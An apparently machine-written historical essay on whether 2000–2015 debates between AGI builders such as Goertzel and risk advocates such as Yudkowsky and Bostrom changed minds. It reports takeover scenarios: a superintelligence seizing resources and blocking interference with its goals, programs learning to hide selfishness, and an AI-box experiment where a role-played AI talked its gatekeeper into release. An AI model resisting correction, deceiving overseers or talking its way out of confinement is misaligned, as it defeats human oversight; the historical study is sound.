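# Did debates between AGI builders and AI-risk advocates change anyone's mind? The record from 2000 to 2015

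## The dispute, the people, and what counts as a change of mind

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and reason across as wide a range of tasks as a human can. Between about 2000 and 2015, people trying to build one argued, mostly in public and in writing, with people who thought such a machine could end humanity. Nobody had an AGI to test the claims on, so both sides reasoned from designs, analogies and thought experiments. They argued first on mailing lists and later on blogs and at conferences, and enough of their writing survives to ask whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

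The builders designed, coded or funded a system they hoped would become an AGI, or worked on the theory in order to build one. The risk advocates argued publicly that AGI could cause human extinction, or a comparable disaster, unless someone first solved the problem of its goals. Several people belonged to both groups, either at the same time or one after the other.

### The two positions around 2000

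Ben Goertzel, a former professor of mathematics and computer science, was among the most visible builders. In the late 1990s he and a few friends started a company, Webmind, to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), a memoir of the company, Goertzel writes that they also had a larger purpose, which was to build a program that could read the whole Internet, understand much of it and write back into it, and so might turn the network into a new form of intelligence. At its peak the project had 50 scientists and engineers on four continents. The money ran out in the spring of 2001, but in *Webmind* (2001), an overview of the design from that April, Goertzel still expected a first version within 9 to 24 months if new funding came. He thought that a couple of years after that, the program would be able to rewrite its own source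 code, and that each improvement would make it better at improving itself.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, a risk advocate, gave a fuller list of what such a machine might do for people. He thought a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction, and let people live indefinitely. He also thought it could destroy everything people value, because its designers might choose its first motivations badly and the machine might then be too powerful for anyone to correct.

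Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher in his early twenties, had set out the same worry at book length two years before in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He gave the name Friendly AI to an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans as it grows more capable. He ruled out safeguards that work only while the machine has limited intelligence or believes something false, since those would hold for a while and then fail completely. He also advised designers to assume they could not constrain the machine by force.

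Around 2000, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted AGI soon, as the builders did. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be smallest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could then help to control other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) had similarly set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI, so that it would arrive before nanotechnological war. The two sides disagreed about how much anyone had to understand about an AGI's goals before switching it on.

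### The risk argument in five steps

The case that the risk advocates made over the next fifteen years varied in its details, but most versions ran through the same steps.

1. AGI is feasible, possibly within a few decades.
2. It may improve itself quickly. A machine that can do AI research can work on its own design.
3. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals. A very capable machine could pursue something worthless.
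4. Good goals are hard to specify in a form that a machine can follow.
5. Therefore safety work must come first, before anyone builds a machine capable of improving itself.

Both camps disagreed with the rest of the AI profession about whether AGI was feasible more than they disagreed with each other. Goertzel passed on a rough estimate by Peter Voss, another AGI entrepreneur, that 80% of people in AI did not believe in general intelligence, 80% of the remainder thought it impossible or very distant, and 80% of those left worked on narrow projects anyway. That leaves 4% who thought AGI was within reach and under 1% working on it. The numbers are guesses, but they explain why a builder and a risk advocate might have preferred each other's company to that of university researchers.

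Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about how quickly AI would progress beyond human level. Bostrom thought it much harder to reach human-level AI than to get from there to superintelligence, so the second step might take days. A jump from roughly human to far superhuman ability in days or months is called a hard takeoff, while a rise over years or decades is a soft one. Goertzel accepted that intelligence would grow exponentially once a program could modify itself, but guessed at "years rather than hours". The difference matters because in a soft takeoff the builders could watch a system misbehave and repair it. The speed of takeoff may therefore be a crux, a factual question whose answer would change one side's position.

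The step newcomers most often resist is the one about intelligence and goals, because they think a sufficiently clever machine would see what is right. Bostrom agreed that a superintelligence would be better than people at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. But he thought it could know what humans value without caring about it, and he saw no contradiction in a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. Nor would it reason its way out of that goal, because it would expect to make fewer paperclips if it wanted something else. The same reasoning would keep a friendly machine friendly, which is why so much seemed to depend on the first choice of goal.

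Bostrom limited this argument to machines with a definite, explicit top goal. He granted that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one, and he took that as a reason to build machines that do. Goertzel described the mind behind Webmind as a self-organizing system of many small, partly independent agents, and it is not obvious that the argument covers such a machine.

The early writings are more hopeful about specifying goals than their later reputation suggests. Yudkowsky considered a skeptic's example in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He replied that everybody who hears the story knows at once that this is unfriendly behavior, and that if designers could build an AI with the same full understanding, they might not need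 to compromise at all. Bostrom also suggested that people could ask the superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request. That helps only if the machine already has the goal of doing what they really mean, so designers would still have to solve part of the problem.

Later exchanges put the question in more technical terms. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent tries to maximize that number. The difficulty is specifying the right function. Reinforcement learning defines or trains an agent to collect as much reward signal as possible, which raises the question of what happens when the agent can control the signal itself. A value learner is uncertain what it should value and treats its observations as evidence.

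The conclusion that safety work must come first depends on the other four steps and on the assumption that people will get no second attempt. Bostrom defended that assumption by arguing that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival and could block any attempt to interfere with its top goal. A builder could accept every earlier step and still answer that nobody can learn to make AGI safe without building some. Pei Wang, a builder who keeps an online introduction to the field, makes roughly this argument. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang (2007) reports that most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity, admits that crucial safety problems remain open, and concludes that finding the solutions calls for faster research. Someone could therefore change their mind substantially about one step without changing their view of the conclusion.

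### The people and the places

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel in July 2000. It became the main organization of the risk advocates and changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the website Timelines, its early mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Both the institute and Yudkowsky therefore began as builders, and Yudkowsky became a critic over the next few years. Bostrom became an adviser to the institute in 2004 and the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Luke Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute as an intern in April 2011 and was running it by November. In 2012 he began the *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI*, in which he questioned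 Goertzel, Wang and Bill Hibbard.

Many of the builders were connected through Webmind. Wang was its first paid employee and its director of research, and he brought a half-finished thinking machine of his own. Shane Legg, a younger AI researcher, also worked for Goertzel. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI" when Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article about the risks of future technology. Legg later wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. His adviser was Marcus Hutter, who invented the model. Legg then co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

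Two more people held their own positions. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, took the danger seriously but proposed a different remedy from Yudkowsky's. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist with his own ideas about how to build an AGI, thought the risk advocates had misunderstood what kind of machine an AGI would be.

The circle was small, and its members were often involved in one another's projects. Goertzel praised *Creating Friendly AI* on its opening pages. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for the book that Legg named. Goertzel was research director at the Singularity Institute from 2007 to 2010.

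They also shared meeting places. The oldest was the Extropian mailing list, which the Extropy Institute launched in 1991 for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. According to the web page *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, its members included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", opened in February 2000 and became the main place where Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Hibbard and Loosemore argued. It had stricter rules. In an invitation to an online chat, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderators who preferred advanced subjects to the basics. Builders also had their own list, the AGI list.

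After 2006 the argument moved to blogs. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky used his posts there as the initial content for LessWrong in 2009. Meanwhile, the builders set up the institutions of an academic field. Around 40 researchers came to an AGI workshop in 2006, and annual conferences began in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Wang says that from the beginning, people at these meetings discussed how to make AGI safe.

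### What counts as a change of mind

A change of mind counts here only if the person's earlier view is on record, along with either their own statement of the new view or a visible change in their plans or conduct. The change can run in either direction, so a risk advocate who comes to think a hard takeoff less likely counts as much as a builder who comes to fear one. Praise alone does not count. Goertzel called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", but that is not evidence that he had given up an earlier belief.

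A change of mind can be a change in what a person says is true (belief), what they say should be done (plan), or what they then do (conduct). Yudkowsky drew nearly this distinction in an October 2000 post to the Extropian list. He reported that Goertzel was imagining an AI that would grow slowly and go on working inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped either to persuade him that a very fast rise was more likely, or to get him to agree that it made sense to design for one anyway. Persuading Goertzel about speed would have changed his belief. Getting him to agree to design for the fast case as a precaution would have changed his plan but not his belief, and only safeguards in Webmind's actual code would have changed his conduct. A person's belief can also change without their conduct changing, as when they become convinced of the danger but go on building in the hope of getting there before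 someone more careless.

The cause a person gave for each change also matters. *The Plan to Singularity*, for example, originally called for an open-source AI project and a whole industry around it. After founding the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky added a note that marked much of the document as obsolete and replaced the project and industry with a private research team. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of how to build a self-improving AI, which might now take fewer resources than he had thought. Both plans and his reason are on record, and the reason came from his own technical work rather than from an opponent. Webmind's closure changed what Goertzel could do far more abruptly, and the cause was money. People can be wrong about their own reasons, and an argument may arrive together with a job, a grant or a friendship. Still, a stated cause is usually the best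 evidence available, and it carries more weight when the timing fits.

Much of any persuasion that happened left no trace, because people talked privately and some of the mailing lists were private. Yudkowsky launched the Singularitarian list in March 1999 to help bring about smarter-than-human intelligence as fast as possible, and he restricted membership partly so that members could discuss "semi-private issues". The records of the open lists are also incomplete. According to a reader's comment on the interactive Extropian archive, the list's later public archive begins about a year and a half after the earlier one ends. Most subscribers to any mailing list read without posting, and because they had no public position to defend, they may have been the easiest to persuade. People who stopped posting are also hard to interpret, since some may have lost the argument and others may have lost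 patience.

Memoirs fill some of these gaps, but they can be biased, incomplete or mistaken. Sandberg (2024), a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, warns that his history of it, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is neither unbiased nor complete. People also misremember simple facts. Goertzel dates the publication of *Artificial General Intelligence*, a book he edited, to 2005, while Wang dates it to 2006. A recollection of why somebody changed their mind ten years earlier is harder to check than a publication date, so a post from the time is better evidence where one survives.

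## How Yudkowsky went from builder to critic, 1998–2003

Yudkowsky's mailing-list posts from 1998 show what he believed before he changed his mind, and in September 2008 he described the change in a series of essays for Overcoming Bias, which the website Read the Sequences now republishes. In 1998 he thought people should build a superintelligence as fast as they could and let it decide what was right. By the end of 2002 he thought the machine he had wanted to build would have killed everyone, and he had given up his plan to start writing code.

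### The exchange with Bostrom, December 1998

In December 1998 Yudkowsky, then nineteen, was arguing on the Extropian list for reaching the Singularity as soon as possible. The list used that word for the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. He wrote that nobody knows what objective morality requires, so people can only assign probabilities to moral claims. He argued that a superintelligence could do much better, and that the best thing humans could do was to create one and leave the moral questions to it.

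Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, objected on December 4 that people already know some simple moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If it is also better that the people now alive survive, he argued, then it matters when and how the Singularity comes. He was fairly sure that it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if that dramatically raised everyone's chance of living through it.

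Yudkowsky replied the same day that humans had nothing to add to a superintelligence's moral reasoning. If saving people really was the moral thing to do, he argued, superintelligences would follow the same reasoning and save them, and if the reasoning was wrong, they would ignore it. He recognized that this argument failed if superintelligences turned out not to follow morality at all. In that case "we have a REAL problem", he wrote, but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". He opposed delay because a longer wait would give humanity more time to wipe itself out.

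Bostrom addressed that gap in his next message, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted at length on December 6 before rejecting it. Bostrom was not at all certain that a superintelligence would be moral, since some very intelligent humans are very wicked. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognize what is good, but whether it would act on that knowledge was "a different question" that depended on how much weight it gave to morality when making plans. He therefore argued that builders should give it strong moral drives from the start.

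Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". His reasons included much of the case that risk advocates later made. He asked what would happen if the designers chose the wrong values, or values that conflicted. He imagined a machine with too rigid a definition of "human" that kept people alive for billions of years, forbade them even to relieve their boredom, and left them screaming. He argued that any error in the initial goals would either cancel out or grow as the machine developed, and he had no idea where a growing error would lead. He gave a 1% chance that built-in constraints could produce a paradise where the alternative was extermination.

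So Yudkowsky already believed that good goals are hard to specify, and he expected AGI to be feasible and to improve itself. But he rejected the argument's step about intelligence and goals, because he trusted a sufficiently intelligent mind to converge on the right answers and act on them. He concluded that designers should program it to look for correct answers and should not give it any of their own. Without that trust, the same fears become a reason not to switch the machine on. The two men therefore disagreed about what to do largely because they disagreed on one question, whether a mind that knows what is right must also want it.

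Yudkowsky accepted the implications of his position. In a passage that another list member, Paul Hughes, quoted on December 6, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "willing to accept that extermination may be the ethically correct thing to do". He would defer to the superintelligence even if he knew that everyone would die as a result. He told Bostrom that it would be immoral to make sure the machines were kind to humans.

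Bostrom (1998) set out his own plan on December 7. He said designers should define a moral system that places great value on human survival, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He did not think the definition had to be exact, because a superintelligence could work out what moral system people have, even if they had never spelled it out, and how they meant it to apply in particular cases. The designers could also add safeguards, such as a clause that let humans overrule the other rules by democratic decision. He answered "Then possibly we're fucked" to the question of what would happen if the designers got it wrong.

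Bostrom assumed, as he still did in his 2003 paper, that the machine would do most of the interpretation. His distinction between recognizing the good and being motivated by it applies to his own proposal too, and in this exchange he did not explain how anyone would program that motivation. He hoped to use the Christmas holiday to write a paper on controlling a superintelligence.

Neither man changed his mind on the main question, and Bostrom suggested that they would have to agree to disagree. They did reach agreement on a side issue, whether people can argue rationally about something that one of them believes he knows. After Bostrom explained that by "know" he did not mean complete certainty, Yudkowsky wrote that they were "basically in agreement".

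### A worry about donors, and a contingency plan

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument that he had been relying on since 1997. It used expected utility, which scores an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Either life has meaning or it does not. Call the probability that it does p. If life is meaningless, every outcome is worth zero, so for any action:

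expected utility = p × (value of the action if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is zero whatever anyone does, so it cannot affect the choice. People should therefore act as though life has meaning. Humans have failed for thousands of years to find that meaning, so they should build a superintelligence to find it for them.

By 2008 Yudkowsky saw many flaws in this. He had treated value as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain, with "meaningless" as the zero point. The calculation works just as well if every outcome is worth 100, so that everything is equally meaningful. He had also assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to compel any mind is the same as what humans mean by "right". The formula also leaves out people who care what happens to them whether or not the universe does.

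In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls that his doubts began in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. He could have dismissed the thought on his own premises, because if nothing is right, respecting people's wishes is not right either. But such people would have a reason to oppose his project and back a different one, and he had been counting on no one having a legitimate conflict of interest over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would probably prefer not to die, whatever philosophers concluded. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helped him out of altruism should get what he thought he was paying for.

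Yudkowsky therefore began to ask how he could give an AI a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not derive their motives from pure logic. He expected this to be a small repair. By his account, the work itself changed him, and his reasons for starting it hardly mattered. He had previously left morality to the machine, but now he had to think about how to put one into a program, and he got better at this with practice.

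The main product of this work was *Creating Friendly AI*. According to Timelines, version 0.9 came out on April 18, 2001, and version 1.0 on June 15. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky describes Friendly AI at that stage as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". With that plan in place, the project would survive even if his old theory of morality was wrong, so he could admit a 10% chance that it was, and later a 20% chance.

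Yudkowsky's belief was shifting from 2000 onward, but his plan hardly changed. He dropped the open-source project of 1999 but still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. According to Timelines, the institute announced in July 2001 that it had formally begun to develop its own programming language, Flare. In March 2002, while still preparing to build an AGI, Yudkowsky ran the first of his "AI box" experiments to try to show how hard it would be to keep one confined. He played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, into letting it out, and Russell did.

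### The general idea of an optimization process

In April 2002 the institute put a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter for Goertzel's book online. The chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), divides general intelligence into five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's picture of an AI closely resembled his picture of a human mind, and asked whether he was staying too close to the human model. Yudkowsky replied that engineers probably could not build the alternative, which he called a "Completely Alien Mind Design", because they would not understand it while building it.

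By 2008 Yudkowsky thought this a poor excuse, like insisting that a flying machine must have feathers because one does not understand flight. At the time, though, it satisfied him, and he answered Gilliam without conceding anything.

Yudkowsky attributes the break to a science fiction story he was trying to write. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he explains that the plot involved a mindless physical effect that forced a particular outcome to occur. The effect would also force the earlier events leading to that outcome, so they would look planned. Until then he had contrasted human intelligence with natural selection. The effect was neither, so he looked for what all three had in common. He concluded that each was an optimization process, meaning one that narrows the future to a small part of what is possible.

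A bridge is a rough example. The steel and stone in a valley could be arranged in countless ways, and almost none of them would make a working bridge. Engineers produce one of the rare arrangements that work. Natural selection, without wanting anything, does something similar when it produces a wing.

The idea mattered because it left out the person people tend to imagine when they hear that a machine has a "goal". A person can have second thoughts or notice that an instruction is not what the boss really meant, but nobody would expect that of the device in the story. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI in the same way, as a mechanism that takes in information, uses a model to predict which actions lead to which outcomes, scores the outcomes with a utility function, and acts to get a high score. With a different function, the same mechanism would steer just as effectively toward something else.

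This is very close to Bostrom's 1998 distinction, restated in terms an engineer could use. Knowledge of what humans consider right would belong in the model, while the motive to act on it would have to be in the utility function. More intelligence gives the machine a better model but does not by itself change its goals.

With this picture in mind, Yudkowsky looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. He thought that, as far as the design was coherent, it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He did not explain why, and a commenter at Overcoming Bias complained that the connection was missing. Probably the reason is that a machine told to do whatever is right, but not what that is, can still work out that computing power and energy are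 useful for almost any purpose. It would collect them while it looked for the answer, and if there were no answer of the kind it was looking for, it would go on collecting them.

The argument is weaker for machines that do not maximize a utility function. A commenter, Roko, objected that many agents do not, and thought it dangerous to commit to building a superintelligence that does. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not such maximizers but stood by the insight. Another commenter did not see why the idea was important, and attributed this to having always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms. Yudkowsky may have needed the idea more than others did, because he had started out thinking of a superintelligence as a wiser kind of person.

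### Why the plan outlasted the belief

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that in late 2002 he concluded he had to stop, admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI, and say that he was not ready to write code. This was about two years after he first thought of Brian Atkins.

Yudkowsky attributes the delay to conceding too little at a time. After each small shift in probability, he could adjust his arguments for starting soon and keep the plan. The plan had rested partly on the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. He gave up that assumption gradually, so he was never shocked into rechecking everything he had built on it. He recommends admitting one huge mistake rather than many little ones.

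This fits the dates but is incomplete. Yudkowsky also says that the contingency plan gave him a line of retreat, which let him question his theory of morality without feeling that everything was lost. If doubt had meant closing the institute, he might not have let himself doubt in 2000. The gradual approach may have both delayed his change of plan and made his change of belief possible.

One of the other reasons he gives is status. Among people working on AGI, he writes, it was respectable to have code, or at least to be ready to write some once the money arrived, but there was no recognized position for someone who intended to build an AGI and was still working out how. Goertzel disagreed in a comment, saying this was simply "theoretical AI research" and that plenty of academics did it.

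Yudkowsky also says that he had conceded in argument that the project could fail and kill people, but had never felt it. He compares himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but does not wear a seat belt. Like many builders, he used to say that careless competitors would win if he slowed down, a worry that Shane Legg raised again in the comments on the 2008 essay. Yudkowsky came to suspect that, to builders who say this, losing the race feels much more real than making a fatal mistake themselves.

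Yudkowsky's later conduct matches his new plan. When a reader asked in 2008 how his past failures had affected him, he answered that they had so far prevented him from writing code and had led him to spend a lot of time on better theories of Friendly AI. Six years without writing code is better evidence that he changed his mind than his memory of how he felt, although it does not show that he could have built anything dangerous. One hostile commenter ridiculed the idea that only great self-restraint was stopping him from building it.

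### Did Bostrom's argument have any effect?

Bostrom had made the decisive objection four years before Yudkowsky stopped, but Yudkowsky does not mention him in any of these five essays. He credits the thought about Atkins, the technical work that followed and the unfinished story. He remembers having a ready answer to the familiar objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic. He had grouped that problem with the mysteries of consciousness and why anything exists, and had declared them all too hard for humans. He took this as one more reason to build a superintelligence. He says he was good at refuting other people's positions at the time but had no interest in testing his own. If that is accurate, he treated Bostrom's argument as something to refute, and it had little other effect on him then.

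But part of the 1998 exchange looks very much like what came later. On December 7 Bostrom wrote that even if it were slightly immoral to put a premium on human survival, people should still do it, "simply because we want to survive". He wanted to live whatever morality turned out to require, and Yudkowsky remembers first thinking about nearly that kind of person in 2000. Bostrom had also recommended protecting humans as "a wise moral insurance policy", in case human life proved to have great moral value. Friendly AI also began as insurance, though against the possibility that nothing had objective value.

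Yudkowsky may have absorbed these ideas and forgotten their source, or he may have reached them independently. The similarity does not show which, and a post from 2000 crediting Bostrom would be much better evidence. Most plausibly, the argument helped but was not enough by itself to change his mind. In 1998 it came from an opponent, and accepting it would have meant giving up his reason for hurrying. In 2000 a similar idea concerned a man who was funding the work, and Yudkowsky could accept it without giving up the project.

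This account relies on Yudkowsky's own memoir. He warned readers in 2008 that he could not bear to read his old writing, that he was unsure of the order of events or even the years, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. He was also writing to teach readers to admit mistakes quickly, and a sudden realization suits that lesson better than a gradual one.

Yudkowsky's 2008 memoir seems to overstate how much his worry about safety influenced at least one decision. In it, he described dropping the open-source plan as the one change of strategy he made after he stopped assuming that AI was safe. But in a note he added to the plan at the time, he said the main reason was that he better understood how to build a self-improving AI.

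The date of the reversal is also uncertain. A commenter at Overcoming Bias thought it had mostly happened about a year earlier, and remembered feeling "intense relief" when the document on Friendly AI came out in late 2000 or early 2001. The published versions date from April and June 2001, so the commenter's memory was probably a little off too. Both accounts could still be right, because someone reading *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 could see that Yudkowsky now took the danger seriously without knowing that he would later abandon the plan to start coding.

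In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader called Dynamically_Linked tried to date the second change more closely. The reader had found a post of December 9, 2002, in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research into enhancing human intelligence if someone would provide at least $100 million a year. The reader could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote it before or after he decided to stop.

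Yudkowsky opens the same essay by describing his attempt to change someone else's mind. An AGI hopeful was very impressed with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, keep those that score best on a fitness measure, and vary them to produce the next generation. The man thought he could get a good AI this way with the right fitness measure. Yudkowsky says he "sort-of-succeeded" in convincing the man that this would not work and that he had to take Friendly AI into account. The man then lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought this reaction too proud because it exaggerated the importance of the man's work, and says he took care not to react the same way to his own mistake. He does not name the man or say what the man went on to build.

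## Goertzel and Yudkowsky on the mailing lists, 2000–2005

While Yudkowsky was revising his own views, he was also trying to change Goertzel's. By October 2000 Goertzel had read one of Yudkowsky's designs for a self-improving AI, and the two had traded comments about Friendly AI on SL4. Yudkowsky reported that they would wait to discuss it more fully until he had read the new documents on Webmind and Goertzel had read his unpublished section on Friendly AI. He hoped to change Goertzel's mind about takeoff speed, or at least to change Goertzel's plans.

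### Designing for a takeoff you do not expect

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used the example of a toll bridge to explain why a builder should design for a fast takeoff whether or not they expect one. A cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The engineer's assumption is safer for design because a bridge built for tanks can also carry minivans. Yudkowsky argued that designers should likewise prefer an AI that would stay friendly through a takeoff of hours or weeks without human help, because it would probably stay friendly in easier conditions too.

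Yudkowsky also argued that an AI controlling traffic can endanger a few million people, while a superintelligence could affect billions. A 0.1% chance of a superintelligent AI would therefore matter about as much as the certainty of a traffic-controlling one. He did not accept this arithmetic strictly, but he thought it showed that designers should prepare for what matters most as well as what is most likely.

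A builder could accept both arguments and still reject the precautions if they were too burdensome or made the machine worse. Yudkowsky recommended overdesign "especially when it costs very little", and he admitted that sufficiently pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible. Goertzel eventually raised this kind of objection, because he came to think that the goal system Yudkowsky recommended for safety was itself likely to break.

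### Goertzel expects indifference

On October 1, 2000, Goertzel told the SL4 mailing list that he had no big concerns about an AI becoming evil through its own motives. He worried more about evil people using it. He wrote that AIs on the Internet would grow up serving people and would have no built-in urge toward aggression because they would not come from a world of predators and prey.

Goertzel had already thought about how machines might behave toward one another. Webmind's staff discussed this at length on an internal mailing list, and their simulations suggested that a community of programs works better when each is happier if the others are happy. But Goertzel saw that a single selfish program could exploit such a community and that others would then copy it. He thought the only workable remedy was for the rest to refuse to deal with selfish programs, and he expected the selfish ones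 to learn to hide their selfishness.

The two men got further in January 2001, after Goertzel read part of a draft on Friendly AI. He posted his side of the exchange in his online diary, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel, 2001). He praised Yudkowsky's argument that AIs need not be aggressive or jealous, but this was hardly a concession, since he had said something similar in October. He did not agree that AIs would stay friendly, and thought indifference to humans might become "an inexorable attractor", a condition that a system tends to reach from many different starting points.

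One of his reasons was that AIs would find other AIs more interesting than people, much as most people find other people more interesting than computers. He also expected AIs to compete for limited computing power. In his experiments with genetic algorithms, the starting point had made little difference to the result. If more paths led to indifference than to friendliness, he expected AIs to end up indifferent.

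Yudkowsky replied that evolution requires imperfect copying. He asked why a friendly AI would copy itself at all, or let its copies have different goals. Goertzel answered with the example of an AI that thinks of a change that might make it smarter but cannot predict all the effects. Rather than risk the change on itself, it makes a modified clone and waits to see what happens. He agreed that the first AIs able to copy themselves without human help would probably want to keep their offspring friendly, but he doubted that this would still be true 99 generations later.

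Goertzel, the builder, was more pessimistic on this question than Yudkowsky, the risk advocate, but the prospect troubled him less. A few days earlier he had told a questioner that the things he valued most in humanity, such as intelligence, love and creativity, could continue in other forms of life, and that he did not see "human-ness itself as a virtue". He therefore had less reason than Yudkowsky to treat drift as an argument against building AGI.

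### A friendliness goal for Novamente

After Webmind closed, Goertzel and his collaborators worked on a new design, Novamente. Yudkowsky asked him to describe its goal system, and in March 2002 Goertzel posted a draft, *Novamente goal system*, to SL4. The design included a goal named MaximizeFriendliness. Novamente had no fixed goal hierarchy, but programmers could approximate the one Yudkowsky wanted by keeping MaximizeFriendliness constantly active and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as subgoals of it.

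Yudkowsky argued that friendliness should be an AI's top goal because such an AI would change itself only in ways it expected to make it friendlier. Goertzel thought the AI could still err in a revision and become slightly worse at judging what is friendly. It would then use that poorer judgment to plan the next revision, and the errors might build up. As an illustration, if each revision preserved 99% of the original meaning and nothing corrected the losses, about 37% would remain after 100 revisions.

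Goertzel considered adding a second goal of never letting the concept of friendliness change substantially. He thought this would probably fail, because a concept in Novamente got its meaning from its connections to all the other concepts. The part of the program labeled "friendliness" could stay the same while everything it referred to changed.

He tentatively proposed having an AI live in a community of friendly humans. People who spend time together tend to keep the same definitions of things, so the AI might keep the humans' definitions. He admitted that this was not "a demonstrable panacea".

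*Creating Friendly AI* already contained an objection to relying on a good upbringing. It advised designers to assume that an AI would change itself rapidly, without human input or new experience of the world between revisions. If an AI went through thousands of revisions over a weekend, its human friends would have little chance to influence it. Yudkowsky did want programmers to teach an AI what was friendly. But he distinguished between making it able to learn this and making it want to, and he thought the second problem was unique to Friendly AI. Teaching might not help a machine that had no reason to care what its teachers meant.

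### Abstract values at the top

That May, Goertzel (2002) gave a fuller theory in *Thoughts on AI Morality*. It relied on his earlier idea that minds have a "dual network" structure, in which concepts form a hierarchy and the more abstract ones have much of the control over those below them. He thought self-modifying systems would tend toward this structure. He also thought "Be good to humans" was too concrete for the top, so an AI that started with it there would probably rearrange its values. He wanted to start with abstract values and teach friendliness to humans as a consequence of them.

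Goertzel divided the basic values into Easy and Hard ones. The Easy values included creating new patterns, keeping a diversity of patterns and preserving old ones that had been useful. Programmers could define these mathematically and wire them in. When the system satisfied them, a Novamente component called a PleasureNode responded, roughly equivalent to the brain's pleasure signals. The AI's own health was another basic value. Goertzel included it because he had found with prototypes that an early system needed to register at once that using up all its memory was bad, without working out why.

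The Hard values concerned life and happiness. A young AI would have no concept of either. A mature one might, but the concept would be spread so widely through the system that programmers would struggle to find it and connect it to the PleasureNode, and the AI might later undo the connection. Goertzel therefore preferred to train the AI. Teachers would trigger the pleasure signal when it was around living things or happy people, until it learned to value them. For this, Novamente would need better ways of perceiving people, and he was putting off that work for at least a couple of years.

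A difficulty with this theory is that the values Goertzel expected to last were mostly ones an AI could satisfy without people. A machine could produce new mathematical patterns forever with nobody around. The values that would protect people were the Hard ones, which he gave only "a prayer of survival". He recognized part of the problem, warning that a system might become superhuman without learning to tell whether a person was happy.

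Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, objected that Goertzel had confused the structure of categories with the structure of events. A dog is a kind of animal, which is a fact about categories, while buying dog food so that the dog can eat involves events and goals. "Animal" is more abstract than "dog", but that does not make it the buyer's higher goal. Yudkowsky thought that goals usually, and friendliness often, involve mid-level categories that people can easily picture and know how to deal with. Even if friendliness turned out to be highly abstract for an AI, he saw "no great difficulty" in keeping it stable, provided that programmers gave feedback and tied it to concrete examples.

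This is a good reply to the claim that abstract concepts naturally control concrete ones. It does less to answer the worry about accumulated errors, which could affect a goal at any level. The two had argued about such errors a few days earlier. Goertzel compared an AI's goals to the weather, where plausible arguments about stability had proved unreliable once scientists understood chaos. He suspected that the real study of goal stability would not begin until researchers could experiment with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

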